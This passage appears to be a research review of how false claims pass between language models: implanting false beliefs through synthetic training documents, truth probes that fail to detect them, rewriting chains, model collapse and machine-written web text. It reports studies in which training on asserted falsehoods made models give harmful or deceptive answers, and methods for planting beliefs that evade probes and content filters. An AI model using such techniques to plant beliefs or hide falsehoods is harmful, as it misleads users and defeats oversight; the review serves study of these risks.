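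Both findings come from a single 1.5-billion-parameter model with three runs each. Many of the other model and fact combinations the researchers tried could not show whether training on false statements caused lasting damage, because models trained only on true statements also played the game badly, either from the start or after correction.

### How deeply a model holds a false claim

False claims only weakly affected decisions in the capital game, but the models trained by Slocum and colleagues used false claims in code, safety advice and budget estimates. Their training documents were much more varied than sentences about capitals and described each claim's background and consequences. They compared these documents with paraphrases of one description and found that variety was a major reason the models applied the claims in other tasks. A false claim may therefore affect decisions more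 when it appears in many kinds of text than when it appears in the same number of near-identical sentences.

The plausibility of the false claims also mattered. Slocum and colleagues sorted their 24 claims by plausibility into four groups. The most plausible claims concerned events after the model's training data ended, so nothing in the data contradicted them. The second group contained false accounts of earlier events, and the third contained subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The last group contained obvious falsehoods, such as the altered law of gravity. The trained models usually stood by claims from the first three groups in a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions, and they often defended the claims with supporting details from the documents.

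Reasoning for longer barely changed how strongly a model believed the false claims. The researchers implanted six of them in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before answering, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case, it noted that 350 °F was the usual advice for baking cakes but still settled on 450 °F. It rarely reversed a view it had adopted early in its reasoning.

Slocum and colleagues also checked the models' internal activity for signs of disbelief, using a simple classifier, called a truth probe, trained to separate true statements from false ones. For most claims that weren't obvious falsehoods, the probe classified the implanted version as true and the real fact as false. A stricter probe, trained partly on other implanted falsehoods, could still pick out most of the false claims, but it failed on all the claims about later events and on three of the five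 about earlier ones. Even where it succeeded, it may have detected the documents' wording instead of disbelief, because they contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

Marrant's false birth year is more like the plausible claims than the law of gravity. It contradicts no general knowledge, and a student model may have read little or nothing about her before. If the student learned the false year, further reasoning would probably not expose the error.

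### When a model repeats what it doesn't believe

A model can also learn to state a falsehood while retaining the true fact. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that this can change how the model answers questions unrelated to its training data. They measured *misalignment*, which here means harmful, deceptive or otherwise concerning answers to such questions.

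The researchers chose 12 facts for which a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model strongly preferred the true version to a false one, and created two sets of training answers for each. For the first set, they instructed a model to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. For the second, they gave the model a description of a coherent world in which the false version was true. They removed these prompts before training, so the student saw only questions and answers.

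Both versions of the training data taught the student to state the same falsehood, but the coherent version produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Students trained on the coherent version also generally believed the falsehood more, as measured by a truth probe. Among students trained on the instructed version, those that still believed the true fact more tended to be more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. The student trained on the Pluto falsehood was an exception, as it was more misaligned than its remaining belief in the true fact would predict.

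Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a similar pattern with wrong answers to maths problems. The share of misaligned answers rose from 4 percent after training on the mildest errors to over 60 percent after training on the most absurd ones. Two content filters each flagged at most 2.2 percent of any dataset about a single false fact, because none of the text was harmful in itself.

This makes bad behaviour a less reliable warning sign, because a student that fully accepts a plausible falsehood may behave normally in every other respect, while one that learns to repeat an obvious falsehood may not. It is uncertain whether belief explains the difference, since the two sets of answers also differed in wording and the evidence is a correlation. The experiments covered only Qwen and Gemma models and one training method, LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. They did not include training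 on documents like those of Slocum and colleagues.

### Are repeated falsehoods a fair model of hallucinations?

In all these experiments, researchers deliberately put chosen false claims in the training text. A teacher's hallucinations are unplanned and may contradict one another or appear only once, so the dose that matters is the amount of text making a particular false claim, not the total amount of false text. Suppose three passages correctly give Marrant's birth year as 1947 and a teacher writes 20 more that are all wrong. Whether those 20 all give 1952 or each give a different year, 87 percent of the passages are false, but in the second case 1947 is still the most common year.

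The experiments are a reasonable model of systematic errors, which one teacher may repeat in many texts and several teachers may share. But Slocum and colleagues' documents may exaggerate the effect, because their details supported the false claim. If a hallucinated biography gives a wrong year, the rest of the text might be unrelated to it.

The experiments probably overstate the danger of scattered errors about well-known facts. Tian and Rizoiu's false statements made up about a third of the training tokens at the higher dose, whereas a stray false statement about the capital of France would be vastly outnumbered by true ones. For obscure facts, the experiments could overstate or understate the danger. In most of them, the false text had to replace something the model already knew. A student that has never read about Marrant has no correct year to replace, so it may learn a false one more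 easily. But it may also learn nothing from a single mention, and none of these experiments tested a dose that low.

Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research in which models resolved conflicting claims based on how often each appeared or how trustworthy its source seemed. A teacher's errors might therefore influence a student more if they are written in the style of an encyclopedia than if they read like a careless forum post. Hallucinations can also teach a student to answer when it doesn't know, even if each false claim, such as a wrong birth year, appears only once.

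A more realistic experiment would start with text a teacher model generated normally. Researchers would count how often each false claim appeared and how many true statements on the same point were in the student's training data, then test which claims the student learned. This would be easiest with invented people, because the researchers would know everything the training data contained about them.

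## What happens to facts when models rewrite text repeatedly

A text may pass through several language models before anyone trains on it. For example, one website's chatbot summarizes an article about Ilse Marrant, a second website's chatbot rewords the summary, and a third's translates the result. Each model receives only the version before its own. Researchers imitate this with a *transmission chain*, in which each model rewrites the previous model's text. Nobody retrains the models, so any change in the facts comes from the rewriting alone.

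### From human retelling to model chains

The method comes from research on how people remember and pass on stories. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) traces it to work Bartlett published in 1932. One person reads a story and retells it, the next person receives only that retelling, and so on. Human chains are usually short. *From Storytelling to Facebook*, an experiment with 1,080 people in Britain, used three people per chain, which it describes as standard.

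People in these chains tend to keep negative information over positive, social over nonsocial, and details that fit a stereotype over details that don't, according to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of the method. In 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave similar material to ChatGPT and found many of the same tendencies. If these tendencies carry over to biographies, a retelling of Marrant's life would be more likely to keep a quarrel with a colleague than her birth year.

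Acerbi and Stubbersfield measured how much of each kind of information the retellings kept from the original, but not what the model made up. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* also counted inventions and found more of them in the human retellings.

### One article over 100 rounds

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of what happens to facts when models rewrite text repeatedly. In each round, a model translated an English text into another language and back. The researchers ran 100 rounds on 150 texts from each of three collections: news articles, book summaries and film scripts. The texts were 100 to 200 words long. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and were instructed to preserve all of the original meaning.

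One news article opened with a sentence about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his lorry on a bend and wrecked a passing £50,000 car. The table shows versions of that sentence after Llama 3.1 8B translated it into Thai and back.

| Round | Who paid or received money | What the sum refers to | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A lorry driver paid a fine | £50,000, the car's value | Slabs fell off the lorry on a bend and wrecked a passing car |
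| 2 | A lorry driver paid a fine | Up to £50,000, the car's value | One stone slab fell off on a bend and damaged a passing car |
| 10 | A bus received a fine | $50,000, the fine | A large rock came off the bus at a bend, and passing cars swerved off the road |
| 50 | A bus received compensation | $50,000, the compensation | A large rock hit the bus as it changed lanes, causing an explosion |
| 100 | A small car received compensation | $50,000, the compensation | A large rock collided with the car, causing an accident and an explosion |

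The driver and the bend disappeared, the slabs became a rock, and the model added an explosion that wasn't in the original. The number 50,000 was still there after all 100 rounds, but it was in a different currency and referred to something else. A check for the number alone would have missed this. Most of the errors had appeared by the tenth round.

### Languages, models and settings

Mohamed and colleagues measured accuracy across all the texts with FActScore, using the original text as the reference. FActScore measures factual precision, so a version that drops half the facts and gets the rest right can still score well. The table shows the average rate at which the score fell for news articles.

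| Language between the English versions | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| German | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Dutch | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Vietnamese | 0.008 | 0.027 |
| Chinese | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Thai | 0.018 | 0.038 |

These rates can't describe a steady loss per round, because 100 rounds at 0.038 would remove more than the whole score. They are more useful as a ranking. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that languages close to English, and languages common in the models' training data, cause smaller losses. The alphabet alone can't explain the differences, since Vietnamese uses Latin letters but did worse than French, German or Dutch.

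The researchers expected mixed chains to lose facts faster. When they chose Llama or Mistral at random for each translation, the chains lost facts at a rate of 0.007 through French and 0.035 through Thai, close to the rates for the weaker model, Mistral, on its own. They then sent each text through both French and Thai in every round. After 10 rounds, the original text supported 6.3 percent of the claims. Adding a third model, Gemma, raised this to 7.5 percent, while adding German and Chinese lowered it to 5.4 percent. The chains with four intermediate languages had made 50 translations, compared with 30 for the others, so their lower score may reflect the extra translations rather than the greater variety. By round 100, all three kinds of chain had fallen to about 4 percent.

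When the models rephrased English articles instead of translating them, the chain that included Gemma did worst. The number of models in a chain is therefore a poor predictor of how much the chain will distort the text.

Temperature had a clearer effect. At a temperature near zero, accuracy in French chains with Llama dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed stable, but at 1 it kept falling. One article reported that the football body UEFA had fined the English and Irish associations because people booed the national anthems before a match. This was still in the text after 100 rounds near zero. At 0.75, the text described the anthems themselves as "deemed offensive", and at 1 it mentioned only unspecified "incidents" instead of booing.

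Stricter instructions also helped, and the best of three prompts told the model not to add, omit or modify any details. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which reran a telephone game with 15 steps, warns that telling models to be as accurate as possible may make chains look more faithful than they otherwise would. People who rewrite old articles to make them look new are unlikely to give such an instruction.

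### Stable end points

Chains of rewrites are stable at low temperature because a model that always picks the most likely next word produces the same output whenever it gets the same input. A chain that returns to an earlier sentence must therefore repeat itself from then on. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) found that chains of rephrased sentences usually reached such a loop within a few steps. One Qwen model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When the researchers sampled words at random instead, the chains kept producing new sentences for much longer.

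Once rewriting falls into a loop, it repeats the same content, including any errors. If the year 1947 changed to 1952 before the loop began and every sentence in the loop gives 1952, further rewriting will not restore 1947.

Perez and colleagues studied a looser kind of stability, in which texts that start out very different become more alike. They had six models rewrite 20 texts over 50 steps and measured the texts' toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property, they fitted a straight line relating its final value to its starting value:

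$$\text{final}=I+s\times\text{initial}.$$

If $|s|<1$, repeating the process moves every text's value towards the same point, $I/(1-s)$, which they call an *attractor*. Its strength is $1-|s|$. For example, if $I$ is 600 characters and $s$ is 0.4, the attractor is 1,000 characters and its strength is 0.6. A text of 2,000 characters would shrink to 1,400 after one chain and 1,160 after a second.

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense, though some were weak. Attraction was strongest when models had to continue a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. These measurements don't cover factual accuracy, so they would miss changes to the dates in a biography that kept the same length and tone for 50 steps.

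Text can also change suddenly after periods of stability, as *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) found in an early chain of 50 stories. The word "magic" lasted through almost the whole chain, while "learn" disappeared after a few steps.

### How many facts survive

The simplest way to predict how many facts a chain preserves is to give every claim the same probability $p$ of surviving each step, regardless of what happened before. After $n$ steps, the expected share of surviving claims is

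$$S(n)=p^n.$$

If $p$ is 0.98, about 82 percent of the claims survive 10 steps and 36 percent survive 50. Half are gone after about 34.

Real claims differ in how easily they get lost. If a share $w_k$ of the claims has survival probability $p_k$, the formula becomes

$$S(n)=\sum_k w_k\,p_k^n.$$

Suppose that a third of the claims always survive and the rest have an 80 percent chance of surviving each step. After one step, 87 percent remain. About 40 percent would remain after 10 steps and 33 percent after 50, because the fragile claims are lost early and most of those left are the ones that always survive. Applying the simple formula to the 87 percent figure would instead give 24 percent after 10 steps and almost none after 50. Extrapolating from a single rewrite can therefore overstate the long-run loss.

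In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news story about a city called Riverside that plans to renovate its libraries, and marked 26 pieces of information in it. They then passed the story through 100 steps with Gemini 3.0 Flash, and repeated the whole chain 100 times. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number of surviving pieces settled at about nine.

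The next table groups the information by half-life, the number of steps after which half of it was gone.

| Kind of information | Example | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Places, organizations, sums of money, quantities | Riverside; $4.7 million | More than 100 |
| Votes, dates, people's names | 6–3; September 2026; Susan Park | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, quotations, durations | 62 percent in favour | 1 to 3 |
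| Qualifications and disputed claims | "likely to increase" | 1 |

Numbers thus appear at both ends of the ranking. The sum of money was central to the story, while the percentages came from a survey near the end, so a detail's role in the story may matter more than its type. The prompt also asked each model to pass on "the important parts". The final text was only about 50 words long, and most of the missing information had been cut rather than replaced. One story isn't enough to separate these explanations.

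A detail's position in the text can also affect whether it survives. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a model that kept rewriting a growing summary of a user's conversations under a word limit. A line about the user's favourite skincare brand moved from 40 percent of the way through the summary to 93 percent. When the summary grew too long, the system cut off the end, including that line.

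### When "may" becomes "is"

A lost qualification is easy to miss because the fact it qualified can remain. Suppose a parish register is damaged, so an article says Marrant was "probably born in 1947". A rewrite that drops "probably" keeps the year but claims more than anyone knows, and it is false if she was born in 1948.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to compare the certainty of original and rewritten sentences. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20 percent sounded more certain than the original after one paraphrase, and 40 percent did after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase, and later ones added little. Telling models to preserve certainty made increases about as common as decreases, but around 40 percent of the rewrites still changed the certainty.

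Low temperature, which protected facts in the translation chains, made this problem worse. Across the five models tested, always choosing the most likely word increased changes in certainty by 9 to 20 percent, and most of the added changes were towards greater certainty. A developer who lowers the temperature to keep names and dates accurate may therefore lose more of the wording that marks them as uncertain.

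Repeated rewriting can make a text sound more or less certain, depending on its starting tone. Ghafouri and Ferrara started chains of rewrites from ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to extremely assertive. Over 100 steps, the tentative versions became more confident and the assertive ones less so, until nearly all had the same moderate tone, which was unrelated to the strength of the evidence.

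### Rare failures and reliable models

The simple formula also assumes that losses are independent. Suppose that each of many documents contains 20 claims and is rewritten 10 times. If each claim has a separate 2 percent chance of being lost at each step, only about 2 percent of the documents will keep all their claims. If each step instead has a 2 percent chance of ruining the whole document, 82 percent will keep all their claims and 18 percent will lose all of them. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a developer choosing training text may find the ruined documents much more easily than small errors in nearly every document.

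Long editing tasks look more like the second case. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models make pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting a set of accounts by category and then merging it again. After 20 edits, documents edited by the three best models scored an average of 25 percent lower on similarity to the original. Around 80 percent of the damage came from occasional pairs of edits that each lowered the score by at least 10 points. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but made it wrong, which would be harder to spot.

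GPT-5.4's score fell to 73 percent after 20 edits and 59 percent after 100. If it had kept losing the same proportion every 20 edits, it would have fallen to 21 percent after 100. The decline slowed but showed no sign of stopping.

A capable model with an easier task can avoid nearly all of this loss. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, had models pass on short work instructions containing 12 invented facts, in formats ranging from ordinary prose to structured lists. After six steps, a strong commercial model kept at least 97.3 percent of the facts in every format. If each step kept 98 percent, the formula would predict 89 percent. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model kept 61 to 82 percent. Mohamed and colleagues tested only fairly small models, so their results probably overstate how much a strong model would degrade a text it had to reproduce faithfully.

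But faithful copying also preserves errors. In Zeng's chains with the small model, a program replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third step. Three steps later, the wrong name remained in 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the format. The models had no way to identify the error, and it had no detectable effect on the surrounding facts.

### From a rewritten page to training data

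This persistence can spread one mistake across many pages. If one website changes Marrant's birth year from 1947 to 1952 and nine others rewrite that site's biography, a student model may be trained on ten pages that give the year as 1952.

A text may also look better after rewriting has damaged its facts. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that people rated texts from the end of their rewriting chains as more credible and polished, although they remembered fewer facts from them. A filter that selects training text for its style could also favor the damaged versions.

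Chains of 50 or 100 rewrites are useful for finding where a text eventually ends up, but a typical web page may have been rewritten only once or twice, or not at all. The first few steps are more relevant to such pages, and they often cause the most damage. Real pages also have human editors, who can return to the original source, whereas each model in the experiments had only the previous version.

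These transmission chain experiments don't train a student model, so they can't show whether a model trained on the hundredth version of the lorry story would learn the explosion as fact. Researchers could test this by training identical students on versions from different points in the same chains, then using direct probes to see which of the changed facts each student had learned.

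## Whether errors grow when models are trained on one another's output

A chain of rewrites passes along one text at a time, whereas a student model merges statements from many texts into one set of probabilities, from which it can generate new text. If a second student trains on that text, and a third on the second student's text, a false birth year for Ilse Marrant could become more common, become less common, or stay about as common.

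### Growth and repair

Suppose that in each generation a share $e$ of the true claims becomes false and a share $c$ of the false claims becomes true again. If $x_n$ is the false share after $n$ generations, then

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + e(1-x_n) - c\,x_n .$$

The false share stops changing when new errors and repairs balance, which happens at

$$x^* = \frac{e}{e+c}.$$

If $e$ is 2 percent and $c$ is 6 percent, the false share settles at 25 percent. A share that starts at zero reaches 14 percent after 10 generations and nearly 25 percent after 50, and one that starts at 40 percent falls toward 25 percent. With no repair, a share that starts at zero reaches 18 percent after 10 generations and 64 percent after 50, and keeps approaching 100 percent. Repair could come from correct statements elsewhere in the training text, from a student's pretraining, or from a developer's filters.

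Errors can also become more entrenched without becoming more numerous. Suppose a teacher gives the false year 1952 a probability of 60 percent, the true year 1947 a probability of 20 percent, and twenty other years 1 percent each. If each generation produces text at a temperature of 0.5 and the next learns the resulting frequencies exactly, the probability of 1952 rises to 90 percent after one generation and 99 percent after two. A test that scored only the most likely answer would show no change, because that answer was already wrong.

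"Amplification" could therefore mean steady growth, growth up to a plateau, or rising confidence in the same errors.

### When new text replaces the old

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning about training models on one another's output. The researchers further trained OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The model then generated the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation on that dataset, used it to generate another, and repeated the process up to the ninth generation. One version of the experiment used none of the original text after the first model, and another gave each generation a random 10 percent of it.

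The first model had a *perplexity* of 34 on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations trained without the original text, but only slightly in those trained with 10 percent of it.

Perplexity is a poor measure of factual accuracy, since one wrong birth year in a long article would barely change it. In the published sample texts, the first model was given a passage about medieval church towers and described an 18th-century church that "dates from the late 19th century", an error it made before any recursive training. The ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours, which is closer to nonsense than to a false claim about churches. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025)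 nevertheless cites an earlier version of this work for the claim that factual errors become entrenched from one model to the next.

In the simplest case of the theory in Shumailov and colleagues' paper, each model learns the frequencies in its data perfectly, but each new dataset is a limited random sample. Eventually, all the examples in a dataset are identical, and the chance that they all show a particular outcome equals that outcome's probability at the start.

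A first model might answer each question in a set correctly 60 percent of the time and give scattered wrong answers otherwise. If each later model is trained on answers sampled from the one before, the answers to each question eventually settle on a single one, which is right for about 60 percent of the questions. The average accuracy of sampled answers stays the same, but the most likely answer, which was right on every question for the first model, is right on only about 60 percent for the last. Repeated sampling has turned random errors, which a student could have corrected, into consistent ones.

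Rarely stated facts disappear first. If a statement appears once in a corpus and the next corpus is a random sample of the same size, the statement has about a 37 percent chance of disappearing. If it appears ten times, the chance is below 0.01 percent. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proved that when this process is repeated, the time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred originally. A student that is never trained on Marrant's birth year might guess it, so a loss of variety can lead to a factual error even if no teacher ever wrote a false year.

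### When new text joins the old

Developers don't usually throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that the training data for Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion to 15 trillion tokens over three versions. They therefore tested both replacing the old data with model output and adding the output to the old data. They trained each generation from scratch, using models with 9 to 125 million parameters. The original data was TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

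When each model's stories replaced the previous data, the loss on test stories rose with every generation. When the researchers kept the earlier data and added the new stories, the loss stayed level or fell. Part of the advantage could have come from having more data, so they also trained models on purely synthetic sets that grew at the same rate. Those models still got worse, though more slowly than when the data was replaced. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the starting data even when models wrote it. Because the experiment measured loss, it doesn't show whether any statement stayed true.

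They also proved a limit on the error for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. Each generation adds $T$ examples whose answers contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ generations, the expected squared error is

$$\text{replacing: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n, \qquad \text{accumulating: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

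When data accumulates, the batch from generation $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the data at the time it is added, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ times the first model's squared error. After 100 generations, the squared error is 1.63 times that of the first model, compared with 100 times if each batch replaces the last. If the data is purely synthetic and grows in size, generation $i$ adds $1/i$ times the first model's squared error instead. The total is then about 5.2 times the first model's after 100 generations, and it keeps growing without limit.

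The proof assumes a truly linear relationship, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, equal-sized batches of at least $d+2$ examples, and noise that averages zero and is independent from one generation to the next. The noise assumptions exclude systematic errors. Suppose every teacher adds the same error in the same direction, and the linear model can learn it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' formula for the fitted weights implies that these errors add up as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. This sum has no upper limit, but it reaches only about 4.2 after 100 generations.

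*Position* (2025) notes that the share of original data shrinks towards zero as data accumulates, but the error probably stays bounded. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) finds that the error also stays bounded for models fitted by maximum likelihood, the principle behind next-word training, given standard assumptions and enough samples. It also constructs artificial cases, outside those assumptions, in which models collapse arbitrarily fast even though data accumulates.

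The table uses the growth-and-repair formula to estimate the false share that training data could reach as it accumulates 10 and 100 model-written batches of equal size. It assumes that the original data is all true and that each model repeats the false share of its training data, with $e$ and $c$ then applied to the new batch it writes.

| Treatment of old data | New errors, $e$ (%) | Repair, $c$ (%) | False after 10 batches (%) | False after 100 batches (%) |
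|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced | 2 | 0 | 18 | 87 |
| Replaced | 2 | 6 | 14 | 25 |
| Kept | 2 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Kept | 2 | 6 | 4 | 7 |

Keeping the old data greatly slows the growth of errors, but they still eventually reach 100 percent without repair and 25 percent with it. For any realistic number of generations, the slower growth may matter more than the eventual level.

### Following facts through the generations

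Researchers can't work out $e$ and $c$ from accuracy alone. Suppose the false share rises from 20 to 21 percent in one generation. Perhaps 2 percent of true claims became false and 3 percent of false ones became true, in which case errors would level off at 40 percent. The rates could also be 10 and 35 percent, in which case errors would level off at 22 percent. Researchers have to follow individual claims to tell these cases apart.

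Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, tested factual knowledge directly. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on short blocks from WikiText-2 for about 15 generations, with the previous generation's model producing 25, 50 or 100 percent of the text. They then asked 100 questions in each of five MMLU subjects, such as world religions and US history, and published the answers to a few of them across generations.

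When 25 or 50 percent of the training text was written by a model, accuracy fell while the answers remained well formed, and it fell sooner at 50 percent. When all of the text was written by a model, accuracy fell early and the model soon stopped giving usable answers. The next table shows answers to a question about what the Spanish wanted in America, which included a quoted passage about the conquistador Hernando Cortés.

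| Generation | 25% model-written text | 50% model-written text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right (confidence 0.999) | Right (0.999) |
| 4 | Right (0.945) | Wrong (0.928) |
| 6 | Wrong (0.936) | Wrong (0.979) |
| 10 | Wrong (0.982) | Wrong (0.927) |
| 12 | Wrong (0.957) | Wrong (0.928) |

Both models switched to the same wrong answer, that the Spanish were escaping oppression at home, and kept giving it with high confidence. On another question, about ancient India, the model with 25 percent synthetic text corrected its initial wrong answer in generation 1 and kept the right one through generation 6, but had returned to the original wrong answer by generation 11.

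These histories are only examples, and the experiment doesn't establish what caused the errors. Keisha and colleagues don't report a comparison with a model trained repeatedly on real text alone, so some of the decline may come from the repeated training itself. They also don't show that the synthetic text contained the wrong answers the models later gave. The prompt also affected how quickly accuracy fell. In US history, accuracy fell to the level of guessing by about generation 6 when the prompt included worked examples, and by about generation 8 when it asked for a short answer. The models probably lost some accuracy because they became worse at following the prompt.

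Accuracy fell more slowly when the training text matched the subject of the test. On world religions, it fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation with text chosen for its relevance to the subject, compared with 0.84 points with general text. Over 15 generations, the losses come to about 1 point and 13 points. If copied falsehoods were the main problem, we might expect more model-written text about religion to do more damage, so forgetting seems at least as likely an explanation.

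The paper also has inconsistencies. All three versions should start from the same unmodified model, but the one for 100 percent synthetic text already answers the Cortés question wrongly at generation 0. An appendix gives average accuracies of 41 to 72 percent for the test of prompt formats, while the corresponding graph stops at 35 percent. It is plausible that answers stay fluent as their accuracy falls, but the exact rates are hard to trust.

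An appendix to *ForTIFAI* (2025) shows a passage about the basketball player Michael Jordan's gambling becoming a coherent but false story over six stages of recursive training. The paper says this happens partly because a model that writes one wrong word then continues in a way that fits the mistake. The next model would then train on several false statements that support one another, which may be easier to believe than a single wrong date.

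### Models that learn from their own reasoning

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) tracks individual false claims in the most detail, but it follows a single model's training rather than a series of students. It studies reinforcement learning on factual questions. Training rewarded a model's written reasoning when it ended in a correct answer, which also made any false statements in that reasoning more probable. For example, if a model correctly names the river that Marrant studied but falsely states in its reasoning that she was born in 1952, it is rewarded for both statements.

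The researchers extracted false claims from the rewarded reasoning of six models with up to 30 billion parameters. At eight later points in training, they gave each model multiple-choice questions that included a false claim among four options. The models chose these claims 4.83 percentage points more often, on average, than just before the update that rewarded the reasoning. For false claims made on questions left out of training, the increase was 0.17 points. The increase for claims that a model had retracted later in the same reasoning was almost as large as for the other rewarded claims. The models also became less likely to admit ignorance about the claims.

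This is the third kind of amplification, in which a model becomes more confident in an error it has already made. The increase is small. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that choosing a claim from a list doesn't mean the model would write it unprompted, although the probability of writing the claims also rose. Two passes of the same training raised accuracy on new questions by about 3 points on general trivia and 9 points on a set of stories and articles, so a model can memorize some of its own errors while becoming more accurate overall.

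### Changing rates

The formula treats $e$ and $c$ as constants, but repair may become harder as errors spread. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions from a store of notes and add their answers to it. The more false notes a model retrieved, the more likely it was to copy the falsehood. Most stores therefore ended up either almost free of the falsehood or dominated by it. In one set of 220 runs, only 3.6 percent ended in the range between these outcomes, compared with the 20.6 percent expected if the results had been spread evenly.

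Chen and colleagues don't claim that this applies to training, where a student learns from the whole corpus rather than a few retrieved notes. But it does show how an average can mislead. If 25 percent of statements are false, every fact might have one false statement in four, and the most likely answers could all be right, or a quarter of the facts might have only false statements.

Repairs can also be incomplete. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then trained them on a different answer. The models gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but still accepted the old one when asked whether it was correct. If Marrant's birth year were corrected in this way, a model might write 1947 but still accept a text that gives 1952. A fresh student trained only on the model's writing would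 learn only the corrected year, while a later version of the same model could keep both.

New errors may become rarer if each teacher is better than the last. In the audit by Yang, the teacher trained on more documents made factual errors in fewer of the documents it wrote. If $e$ started at 2 percent and halved with each generation, the false share would never exceed 4 percent, even if every generation replaced all the old data and corrected no errors.

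### Which experiments resemble practice

Developers combine model-written text with web pages and books, filter it, and often choose a teacher stronger than the student. The main experiment by Shumailov and colleagues resembles this least, because it replaced all the data with unfiltered text from an equally small model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues came closer by keeping the old data, but they added no new human text and filtered nothing, so their test was harsher than practice in those respects. Keisha and colleagues mixed in 25 percent synthetic text, which is also more realistic than using only synthetic text, but they trained one small model on its own unfiltered continuations. The reinforcement learning studied by Atmakuru and Goyal is probably the closest match, since companies train reasoning models in a broadly similar way.

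The starting point of each generation also matters. In one experiment in *SIGMA* (2026), every generation restarted from the same base model, so only the changing data could cause a decline. The models' text still drifted slowly but steadily over 50 generations. The experiment measured how varied the text's representations were in another model, which doesn't show whether the facts changed.

Most of these experiments also have a model learn from its own earlier output. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that little research covers the long-term effects of different models learning from one another. Different teachers might correct errors they don't share, but they would reinforce the ones they do.

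The share of synthetic text in the training data is a poor measure of the risk that errors will grow. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows mathematically that a model trained only on another model's output need not collapse if its sources are stable. The fixed Wikipedia passages behind SYNTH, the dataset in *It's All Training*, are a stable source. If teachers rewrote these passages faithfully, any errors in them would reach every generation of students but would not multiply.

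## How hallucinated text on the web reaches later models

A chatbot's false answer can reach a student model even if no developer chose the chatbot as a teacher. For this to happen, someone has to publish the answer, a crawler has to collect the page or a copy of it, and the text has to get through a developer's filters. Researchers and journalists have documented parts of this path, but none of the best-known cases covers all of it.

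News reports often don't distinguish between two ways a false page can affect a model's answers. In *retrieval*, a chatbot with web search turns the user's question into a query, fetches some pages, adds their text to its prompt, and then writes its answer. The model doesn't change, so a page can affect answers on the day it appears, and the error may disappear when the page does. Only *training* makes the later model a student of the model that wrote the page, because the false statement changes the later model's parameters. The error can't enter the model until the next round of training, but the model can then repeat it without searching, even if the page is gone.

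### How much of the web is machine-written

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, estimated how much model-written text a web crawl contains. They took 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026 by Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. They ran all 490,000 pages through Open Pangram, a program that detects text a language model has written or substantially edited.

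In a Pew Research Center study, a program flagged 10 percent of web pages as written by a chatbot in July 2026. Many of the others were too old for a chatbot to have written them. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the program flagged 35 percent. But only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date that a program can read, and Pew warns that the dated pages are not a random sample of the web.

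The share also depends on the type of website.

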